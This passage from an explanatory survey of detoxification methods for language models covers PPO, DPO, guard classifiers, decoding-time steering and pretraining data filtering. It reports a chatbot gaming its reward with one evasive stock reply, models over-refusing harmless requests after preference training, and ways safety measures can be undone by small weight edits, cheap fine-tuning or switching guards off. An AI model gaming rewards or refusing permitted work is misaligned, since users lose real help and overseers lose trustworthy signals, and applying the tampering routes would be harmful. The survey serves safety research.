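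| 20% provoking prompts, random choice | 4.90% | 0.991 | 0.839 |
| 50% provoking prompts, most probable token | 5.87% | 0.991 | 0.847 |

Random choice probably helped because the chatbot tried more replies and so learned from more rewards. The two quality scores, both medians on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly changed.

Those scores can miss an important failure. The chatbot learned most of what it needed in the first 10 to 20 of 100 rounds of training. After that, its replies depended less on what the user had written, and it often gave the same answer: "I'm not sure what you're talking about. What do you mean by ... ?" This reply is coherent and grammatical, and it receives +1 after almost any message. Only the drift penalty discourages the chatbot from using it everywhere. Villate-Castillo and colleagues had warned that filtering might produce unrealistic replies, but their alternative also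 produced them when training went on too long.

The fall to 4.9% is also uncertain. The paper mentions no separate detector for the final test, so the detectors used in training probably also scored the result. The researchers warn that a model could learn to exploit the detectors' mistakes.

The method also relied on annotators. The detectors screened the 1.5 million comments automatically, so those comments needed no new labels. But Perspective was trained on comments that people had labelled, and ToxDialogDefender was trained partly on the dataset that Dinan and colleagues paid crowdworkers to build. That dataset is one of the paper's own examples of continuous curation.

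### Learning from comparisons

A score of −1 or +1 treats an evasive reply and a thoughtful one as equally good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives the model more information by asking people to compare replies. Annotators see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each reply a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

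probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The developers then train the language model with PPO, using the reward model's score in place of the −1 or +1.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves, by minimising this loss:

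loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − ln(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋))])

Here, y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ is the rejected one. A reply has probability π under the model being trained and π₀ under a frozen copy of the original model. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the civil reply twice as probable and the toxic reply half as probable. The expression in square brackets becomes ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.386, and the loss falls to 0.626.

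The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It would also be 0.626 if the civil reply became half as probable and the toxic reply an eighth as probable. DPO can therefore lower the loss while making both replies less probable, and it doesn't control what the model writes instead.

Pairs are harder to collect than simple labels. *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on toxicity detection, notes that another method, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each reply, which can be cheaper. Existing collections of toxic and harmless comments have roughly this kind of label, though few of the comments were written as chatbot replies.

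### What preference training changes inside the model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO affects toxicity inside GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They first made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, each with one civil and one toxic version. GPT-2 generated the civil versions normally. For the toxic versions, they steered GPT-2 during generation with a probe trained on 561,808 labelled comments.

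Training on about 6,000 of these pairs lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score on 1,199 very provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. For example, the original model continued the word "Holy" with an expletive, while the trained model continued it with "cow". Perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible for toxic words. Each layer of GPT-2 has 4,096 neurons of the kind they studied. Each one responds to a particular pattern in the activations by pushing them in a fixed direction. Some neurons push towards toxic words. One made swear words more likely, and another did the same for "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

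DPO barely changed these neurons. It made tiny adjustments throughout the model that together shifted the activations away from the patterns that trigger the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses rather than removes the model's ability to write toxic text.

They tested this by making seven of the toxic neurons ten times as sensitive. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above the original, and perplexity didn't get worse. Someone with access to a model's parameters could therefore undo this kind of training with a very small edit, at least in a model like GPT-2.

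Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this explanation incomplete. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. This did not reproduce DPO's full effect, as it should have if reduced activity in toxic neurons were the whole explanation.

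| Model | Share of DPO's effect reproduced |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the model away from toxicity and the others pushed it towards toxicity, so the net effect was modest. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts, toxicity fell about as far as it did with DPO, and further in two of the models, partly because they left out the neurons that pushed the other way.

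Both studies imply that the original ability survives, but they have different implications for removing it. A developer could delete a few neurons if they caused most of the toxicity, but there is no small part to delete if the change is spread thinly across the whole model. Yang and colleagues suspect that small disturbances anywhere in the model could bring the toxicity back, but they didn't test this.

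These findings cast doubt on one aim of the BlenderBot experiment, "intrinsic removal of toxicity from model weights". Villate-Castillo and colleagues measured only the chatbot's replies, which can't show whether it had lost the ability to write abuse. But they used PPO, which may change a model differently from DPO.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using general preference data. They trained probes to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. DPO made the replies harder to distinguish in two of the models, KTO made them easier to distinguish, and PPO changed little. ORPO lowered a Llama model's average score on a general conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. The study didn't cover toxicity, but its results are a good reason not to assume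 that every form of preference training works as DPO did in GPT-2.

A newer method aims to erase the difference between how a model represents toxic and civil text. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) attach a small classifier to the model's last layer. They train the classifier to detect whether a continuation is toxic from the activations at each token, and they train the language model to make toxic and civil continuations indistinguishable to the classifier. A second part of the loss keeps the model's predictions on civil text close to those of the original model.

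With this method, GPT-2 Small scored 0.096 for toxicity after toxic examples, compared with 0.151 after DPO. The researchers also report that the model resisted attempts to restore the toxicity, including further training on just ten toxic examples. The method still needs paired examples, and the researchers used those made by Lee and colleagues. A model that can't distinguish toxic continuations from civil ones internally might also be worse at recognising abuse, as Longpre and colleagues found for models trained on filtered text.

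### Letting the model judge itself

Developers can also have the model produce its own preference data. In Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, the method is called Self-Reflective Detoxification, and it works as follows:

1. The model continues thousands of prompts, then picks out the words in its own text that it considers toxic. The most frequent ones, usually 50, become its "signal list".
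2. The model continues a new set of prompts. Whenever it writes a word on the list, the program asks it whether the text so far is toxic.
3. If the model answers yes, it rewrites the text and continues from the new version.
4. The program saves the toxic text and the rewrite as a pair, and the researchers use the pairs for DPO.

The researchers tried this on four post-trained models, with 20,000 prompts from ToxiGen. They also trained copies of the models on ParaDetox, a dataset in which crowdworkers wrote the polite sentences. The table shows the share of continuations that scored above 0.5 on Perspective API for 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts.

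| Model | Before | After ParaDetox | After its own pairs | Highest single score after its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 0.906 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 16.3% | 8.0% | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 33.6% | 13.7% | 0.904 |

The models' own pairs worked better than the human ones, and accuracy on MMLU stayed the same or rose. Toxic text became rarer, but every model still produced at least one extremely toxic continuation, and the toxicity of the worst text hardly changed.

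The comparison with ParaDetox also favours the new method, because the models' own pairs came from the same kind of prompt as the test. On ParaDetox prompts, training on ToxiGen pairs helped Llama 3.2 3B much less, lowering the share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 7.3%.

Producing the pairs is cheap. Llama 3.1 8B took 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts, so 20,000 would take about 43 hours. If a chip costs $3 an hour, the 19,333 pairs this model produced would cost about $130.

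The program checks only text that contains a word on the signal list, so a veiled insult in ordinary vocabulary can pass without producing a training pair. The lists do include some surprising words, such as "not" for Qwen, which had appeared in phrases about whole groups of people not being capable of something. A longer list catches more but requires more checks.

Another limit is the model's own ability to recognise toxic text. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.93 at this on ToxiGen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.69 on real tweets containing implicit hate. Many of ToxiGen's machine-written examples may be easier to recognise than the veiled abuse people write.

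The rewrites can also change what a text means. In one of the examples that Zhang and colleagues give the model to imitate, "That idea is dumb and won't work" becomes "That idea might need some refinement to be more effective." The new sentence no longer rejects the idea and implies that it partly works. Training on many such pairs could make a model less likely to disagree, which is also a risk with the rewritten 4chan arguments.

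Liang and colleagues rely on how most people in a corpus reply, rather than on human preferences or the model's own judgement. Their method, ISAAC, finds conversations similar to the current one and groups the replies by meaning. It then picks new training replies from these groups, giving the largest groups more weight than their share of the replies. The method assumes that most people reply safely.

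Suppose 60% of the replies are kind, 30% are neutral and 10% are hostile. A simple way to favour large groups is to square the shares and rescale them to total 100%, which gives 78% kind, 20% neutral and 2% hostile. But if the kind and hostile shares were swapped, the same step would raise the hostile share from 60% to 78%. Hostile replies could be the majority when people respond to abuse, where agreement is common and calm objections are rare.

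When the researchers applied ISAAC to replies from existing models, the safety score rose from 48.5 to 58.1 for Llama 3 and from 78.6 to 88.6 for Qwen2, but did not rise for Phi-3. Replies became less varied for every model they tried. The researchers present ISAAC as a first, rough step before training with human feedback.

### Where the annotation cost goes

These toxicity experiments relied on labels that people had produced earlier for another purpose, so none needed a large new set of human labels for its main training step.

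| Training | Source of the judgement | Human work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on BlenderBot | Three detectors | Labelled comments and conversations |
| DPO on GPT-2 | A probe that guided the toxic text | 561,808 labelled comments |
| Self-Reflective Detoxification | The model itself | The model's earlier post-training |
| ISAAC | The most common replies | Existing conversations, and labels for the safety test |

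Self-Reflective Detoxification requires a model to judge its own text, which Llama 3.1 8B couldn't have done reliably without earlier post-training. The base version wrongly classified 53% of harmless ToxiGen texts as toxic, compared with 1.1% for the post-trained version. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker models would need extra help.

Reusing labels makes post-training much cheaper than starting again, but the labels go out of date, as a filter's labels do. Developers still need people to read a sample of replies, because the evasive BlenderBot would have done well on an automatic toxicity score.

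A developer who wants new human preferences needs relatively few. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which other developers have used to train more than 200 models, has about 42,000 comparisons in its harmless part. Judging that many would cost about $17,000 at $0.40 each (the earlier estimate for judging a web page), plus the cost of producing the conversations, but the quality of the comparisons is a bigger problem than their cost.

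### What human preferences can teach by mistake

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited that dataset. To build its harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into saying something harmful, then picked the more harmful of two replies, and the other reply became the preferred one. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm, to encourage variety. Their prompts ranged from requests for help with violent crimes to a question about what the model would write in alphabet soup.

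The auditors read about 4,200 of the preferred conversations and sorted them by what the model had done:

- In 11.8%, it refused for a good reason or explained why the request was harmful.
- In 44.5%, it failed to give a useful answer, for example by misunderstanding the question or writing nonsense.
- In 43.7%, it gave a harmful answer, which the crowdworker had preferred only because the alternative was worse.

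Only one auditor labelled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain. A choice between two bad replies still shows which is worse. But developers often train a model to imitate the preferred replies before DPO, and at that stage the model learns from the harmful and useless ones as if they were good.

Chehbouni and colleagues followed this procedure with three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained one copy of each model on the helpful part of the dataset and another on the whole dataset, then counted how many XSTest prompts each copy refused.

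| Model | Harmful requests refused: helpful part only | Harmful requests refused: full dataset | Harmless requests refused: helpful part only | Harmless requests refused: full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse many more harmful requests, but they also refused between 16% and 34% of harmless ones. Some of these apparent refusals may be confusion, because the test counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. GPT-2 used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. This fits the large share of preferred replies in which the original model hadn't understood the question.

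Refusal rates also differed between groups. GPT-2 refused 92% of harmless prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 20% of those that used the word "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the "harmless" part of the dataset, where people were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" were more common in the "helpful" part. The models seem to have learned to treat some groups' names as warning signs, much as toxicity classifiers do.

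To test this explanation, the auditors removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 such words and trained the models again. GPT-2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.7% to 23.2%, but its refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 61.2% to 49.2%. Pythia's refusals of harmless requests rose slightly. The auditors don't recommend this filter as a fix, and it has the same weakness as C4's word list.

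## Can toxicity be stopped while the model is generating?

Developers can prevent most toxic output while a model is generating, without changing its training data or its weights (the parameters it learned in training). They can adjust the probability of each token, alter the model's input, use activation steering, or have a second model check the text. These methods are much easier to update than a filtered corpus, but they add computation to every reply, and the model can still write abuse if someone switches them off.

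### Comparing a polite model with a toxic one

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered GPT-2 Large with two more copies of GPT-2. They trained one copy, the expert, on about 1.4 million harmless online comments, and the other, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 toxic ones. Before GPT-2 chooses each token, all three models give every candidate a logit. A program then combines these scores:

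new logit = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the original model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. The constant α sets the strength, and the researchers used α = 2.

One of their examples is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". With invented scores for three candidate words, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
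|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 51% | 6% |
| his | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 31% | 77% |
| the | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 19% | 17% |

No word list would block "her", but in this sentence the word leads towards violence. The anti-expert scores it higher than the expert does, and that difference is enough to make the model unlikely to choose it. Soft contrastive decoding, which can rewrite training data, uses a similar comparison.

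On 10,000 harmless prompts, DExperts lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.13 but raised output perplexity from 25 to 32. Further training on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, a form of filtering, lowered toxicity probability only to 0.36. Human raters found DExperts and ordinary GPT-2 equally fluent, and picked DExperts as the less toxic only 10% more often than GPT-2. That gap may look small because raters compared single continuations, most of which were probably harmless, while the automatic measure is based on the worst of 25.

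The method needs little data or training time. Liu and colleagues trained an expert and anti-expert in three minutes on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of harmless text, and the pair lowered toxicity about as much as the best earlier method. The method also worked on a small version of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's servers.

DExperts did less well in a later test. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, ran it on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, with GPT-2 almost always choosing its most probable token. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell only from 64% to 56%. This may be because DExperts chooses only among tokens that are already likely under the original model. If the model gives an abusive word nearly all of the probability, DExperts has few alternatives to promote.

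### Looking up toxic text instead of training on it

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, replaced the two experts with two searchable stores of text, one toxic and one harmless. The method works as follows:

1. The developer runs labelled comments through the model. For every position in a comment, the program saves the model's numerical representation of the text so far, together with the token that came next.
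2. As the model writes, the program finds the 1,024 entries in each store whose contexts most resemble the current text.
3. It turns the saved next tokens into two sets of probabilities, giving closer matches more weight. The weight is e^(−d/T), where d is the distance and T is a constant. With T at 100, an entry at distance 50 counts 2.7 times as much as one at 150.
4. It combines these probabilities with the model's own, using the DExperts formula.

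Goodtriever lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.25 to 0.04, and DExperts lowered it to 0.02. (The starting figure is lower than in the 2021 study because Perspective's scores had fallen since then.) Perplexity rose from 24.7 to about 27 with either method. Generating a continuation took 77% longer with Goodtriever and 212% longer with DExperts. Results on larger models varied, with the toxicity probability falling from 0.25 to 0.04 for Pythia 6.9B and from 0.39 to 0.16 for OPT 6.7B.

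The stores did not need human labels. Much smaller stores labelled by Perspective API reduced the toxicity probability to 0.02 or 0.03, slightly lower than with the full human-labelled stores. However, Perspective API also scored the output, so the comparison favours the stores it labelled.

### What an update costs

Pozzobon and colleagues then tested what happens when new kinds of abuse keep appearing. They added toxic comments one subject at a time, covering politics, Muslims, race, LGBTQ people and Christians, with 1,284 to 2,389 comments on each. After adding the last subject, they tested each method on 200 toxic comments per subject.

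| Method | What happens at each update | Expected maximum toxicity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | Nothing | 0.63 |
| DExperts, continued | Train the toxic expert further on the new subject | 0.46 |
| DExperts, retrained | Train it again on every subject so far | 0.37 |
| Goodtriever | Add the new comments to the toxic store | 0.40 |

DExperts did badly when it was trained only on the newest subject, because its toxic expert lost what it had learned about earlier ones. Goodtriever avoids this because the old entries stay in its store, and it performed almost as well as full retraining. *From One to Many* (2024) points out that developers can also correct or delete entries.

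The computing time saved was small at this scale, since training a large anti-expert on all five subjects would take less than ten minutes at the speed Liu and colleagues report. More importantly, neither method requires developers to filter the corpus again or pretrain a new model.

Someone still has to label the new examples, but there aren't many. The five subjects had 9,775 toxic comments in total. At five labels per comment and $0.10 per label, as in the earlier hypothetical project, labelling them would cost about $4,900, plus the cost of finding them. Curation therefore still never ends, but each round becomes a small job. The experiment added new targets of abuse from a single collection of comments, so it doesn't show how well a store would work on slang that emerges years later.

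### Searching for a safer version of the prompt

Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, needs no labelled examples and trains nothing. It does need an existing toxicity scorer. A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and TIDE adjusts those numbers until the continuation gets an acceptable score:

1. The model continues the prompt, and the scorer rates the result.
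2. The program makes 8 or 16 copies of the embeddings, adds different random noise to each, and has the model continue every copy.
3. It uses the scores to estimate which changes reduce toxicity.
4. It moves the original embeddings a step in that direction and stops if the new continuation scores below 0.5. Otherwise it repeats the process, up to ten times.

The estimate in the third step is an average over the noisy copies:

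g = average of [(Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)) / μ] × U

Φ(X) is the toxicity score with embeddings X, U is random noise, and μ sets the noise's size. The program moves X in the direction opposite to g.

Suppose X is the single number 1, its score is 0.8, and μ is 0.1. Noise of +1 moves X to 1.1 and the score falls to 0.7, which gives (−0.1 / 0.1) × 1 = −1. Noise of −1 moves X to 0.9 and the score rises to 0.9, which gives (0.1 / 0.1) × (−1) = −1. The average is −1, so the program increases X, without needing access to the internals of the model or the scorer.

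The words of the prompt stay the same. When the researchers converted the adjusted embeddings back into tokens, they recovered the original prompt every time.

The table shows results on the same 1,199 provocative prompts, with three continuations of 20 tokens each.

| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity | Average seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
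| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% → 0.3% | 0.59 → 0.16 | 4.13 → 5.53 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% → 0.3% | 0.34 → 0.14 | 4.28 → 4.20 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% → 6.0% | 0.57 → 0.18 | 3.54 → 5.21 | 9.0 |

The first column overstates how well TIDE works, because TIDE searches until Perspective's score drops below 0.5 and the test then counts continuations that Perspective scores above 0.5. The researchers therefore also graded the same text with Detoxify, and compared TIDE with RAD, which uses a trained scorer to adjust the probability of each token. At similar perplexity, the average highest toxicity on Qwen was 0.09 for TIDE and 0.24 for RAD. The two scored almost the same on Llama (0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD) and GPT-2 (0.114 and 0.121).

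RAD took about a second per prompt. On Llama, TIDE averaged 3.15 rounds of 17 trial continuations each, or about 54 for one short piece of text. Half of the prompts took 3.3 seconds or less, but a few took much longer. Even a harmless prompt needs one round, because the published procedure checks the score only after the first adjustment.

TIDE would need even more computation in a chatbot, because a reply may run to hundreds of tokens and TIDE would have to generate many versions of it before showing one to the user. More random generation also makes the scores noisier, so the researchers averaged eight continuations for every score, or 72 per round. Perspective then rated none of the continuations as toxic, but GPT-2's perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0. Qwen's rose only from 7.6 to 7.9.

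### Mixing in a second model's output

Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, intervene at the other end, just before the model chooses a token. They trained a small "calibration model" on a safety dataset of about 262,000 examples. The two models represent words differently, so they also trained a matrix, A, to convert the small model's representations into the large model's. As the large model writes, the program mixes the two final layers:

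h = α × A × h_T + (1 − α) × h_B

Here h_T comes from the calibration model and h_B from the large model. When α is 0.1, the calibration model contributes a tenth of the mixture.

The researchers tested four versions of Llama 2 7B on the provocative prompts, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored chat | 41.59 → 41.07 | 4.62 → 4.65 |
| GTL-Delta | 39.15 → 38.56 | 5.64 → 6.18 |
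| Meditron (medicine) | 46.18 → 46.17 | 5.20 → 5.16 |
| Finance | 41.87 → 38.59 | 7.05 → 7.39 |

The method should add only roughly a tenth to the computation, because the calibration model has three layers and the large models have 32. But it barely reduces toxicity, except in the finance model.

The paper's two sample outputs are also worrying. One prompt is about Clint Eastwood's dislike of Hollywood celebrities and the other is a fragment of swearing, but the altered model continues both with "up the upcoming re-election." The paper presents these continuations as improvements. The second makes no sense, and an average perplexity close to the original model's wouldn't reveal such a failure.

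### Checking the input and the output

A simpler approach is to leave the generation process unchanged and add a separate classifier, often called a guard model. It can check the user's message before the chatbot answers, and the answer before the user sees it. If it flags either, the product can refuse or try again. The DeepMind team's output check, which picked among up to four continuations, was an early version of this.

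*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a current open-weight example, with versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe in up to 119 languages, and covers much more than toxicity, including violence, self-harm and illegal activity. Its developers trained it on 1.19 million examples, most of them labelled by a vote among several Qwen models, with a small human-labelled set as a reference.

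A developer must decide how to handle "controversial" text, and the right choice depends on the test. The table gives the largest version's F1 scores on three collections of user messages.

| Test | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Aegis | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The report's headline average of 0.90 over seven English tests takes the better setting's score on each test. A developer who used one setting throughout would get about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of a rival called PolyGuard.

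Guard models can also flag harmless messages that contain suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured this with harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a model. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one such word and 3.5% of those with three. For Granite, another guard model, the rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. The words were not insults, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often guard models would wrongly flag text as toxic.

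Most guard models need the complete reply before they can check it, which delays the reply. Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version that checks each token as the chatbot writes. In its tests, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if a streaming guard triggers at any point, so a small error rate per token becomes a larger one per reply. If a guard wrongly triggered on one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, it would interrupt about 3% of harmless 300-token replies.

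Some newer classifiers are easier to update than any store of examples. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy as input, with the developer's own definitions and thresholds. To cover a new slur, a developer can edit the policy instead of collecting labels. But the model is far from reliable. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger version got 46.3% of cases right when applying several policies at once. That test is strict, since one wrong label makes the whole case wrong, and OpenAI's internal tool scored only 52.2%.

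### Which objections still hold?

None of these methods changes what the model has learned. As with activation steering, anyone who has the weights can run the model without them, and some of the methods also work in reverse. Swapping Goodtriever's two stores would make a model more toxic, as Pozzobon and colleagues acknowledge, and TIDE could be made to search for higher toxicity scores instead of lower ones. Saglam and Kalogerias doubt that reversing TIDE would help an attacker much, because it targets base models, which only continue text. But an attacker could still switch the protection off, and the results from 2025 and 2026 don't weaken this objection for models with published weights. One advantage of leaving the weights unchanged is that the model keeps its ability to recognise toxicity, which strict filtering weakens.

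Methods that use a toxicity detector during generation also inherit its biases, and recent evidence on those biases is mixed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling hateful text from harmless text that looked similar. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew.

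Some apparent bias in toxicity detection comes from the tests. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. The excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points when the researchers controlled for differences between the sentences. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved slurs that group members use among themselves, and the test included such slurs for only some groups. Another model, MiniMax, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech to challenge it. A guard with that flaw would block some of the civil objections that chatbots already make too rarely.

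The newer results weaken the objection that fluency suffers, but only for some models. TIDE left Qwen's perplexity almost unchanged but raised Llama's by nearly half. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports lower toxicity and better fluency than earlier methods, without fine-tuning. None of this shows that long replies stay sensible, because DExperts, Goodtriever and TIDE were all tested with 20-token continuations.

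The extra computation for each reply remains a drawback. OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. But pretraining again also takes a lot of computation. By the earlier rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model. A method that doubled the computation needed for generation would have to run for 9 trillion tokens, or 18 billion replies of 500 tokens each, before the extra computation matched that of pretraining the same model once on a corpus the size of Dolma. A small product might never generate that many replies, but a chatbot that sent one reply a day to each of a billion users would do so in 18 days.

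## When is filtering still the better choice?

Filtering is the better choice when a developer plans to publish a model's weights and wants to keep specific knowledge out of the model, such as how to make a biological weapon. Post-training can suppress this knowledge, but it stays in the weights, and further training can bring it back. If the developer filtered out the relevant text before training, an attacker has to find that text and train the model on it. This argument is much weaker for toxicity, because writing abuse takes little knowledge and examples are easy to find.

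### Knowledge the model never had

Lee and colleagues found that preference training bypassed GPT-2's ability to write toxic text without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering has a deeper effect on knowledge. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, which can help both doctors and weapon makers. Their filter had three steps:

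1. A language model listed technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the subject.
2. A program searched every document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two, and the program kept them without further checks.
3. A small classifier read the rest and removed those that scored above a threshold.

A stricter version skipped the third step and removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. The table compares the unfiltered model with one that used the strict filter throughout and one that switched from the strict filter to the three-step filter for the last 50 billion tokens. Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

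| Model | Biology questions, all options shown | Biology questions, each answer scored alone | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then three-step | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Using all three steps throughout would add 0.83% to the training computation. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour.

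The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times more than models protected only by post-training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects.

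Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

### How durable is the protection?

Running 10,000 steps does not cost much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computation for someone who already had suitable text. In their own experiment, the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

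Text about dangerous biology may be harder to get than the chips needed to train on it. *Deep Ignorance* points out that the biology papers came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Much of the protection therefore comes from the scarcity of the text, whereas anyone can download a collection of abusive comments for free.

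How long the protection lasts also depends on the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It removed the most medical 20% of the corpus, then counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. It also tested the filter combined with suppression, in which one extra step after every 50 ordinary training steps made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters.

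| Protection | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and thousands of times less than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Much of the gap is probably because the two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer exam questions. If that explains the gap, the 100,000-token figure is the better guide for toxicity, which is largely a matter of style.

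Suppression did little harm to general text prediction, though it hurt prediction of biology text somewhat more than filtering alone did. Suppression's advantage over filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest.

Missing information may not be the main reason the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model resists tampering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the model's advantage could disappear when they changed how its weights were expressed without changing its answers.

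### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a model's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the researchers report as a 33% reduction.

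Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The researchers drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. This avoids a problem in Longpre and colleagues' study of toxicity, where the filtered corpora were smaller.

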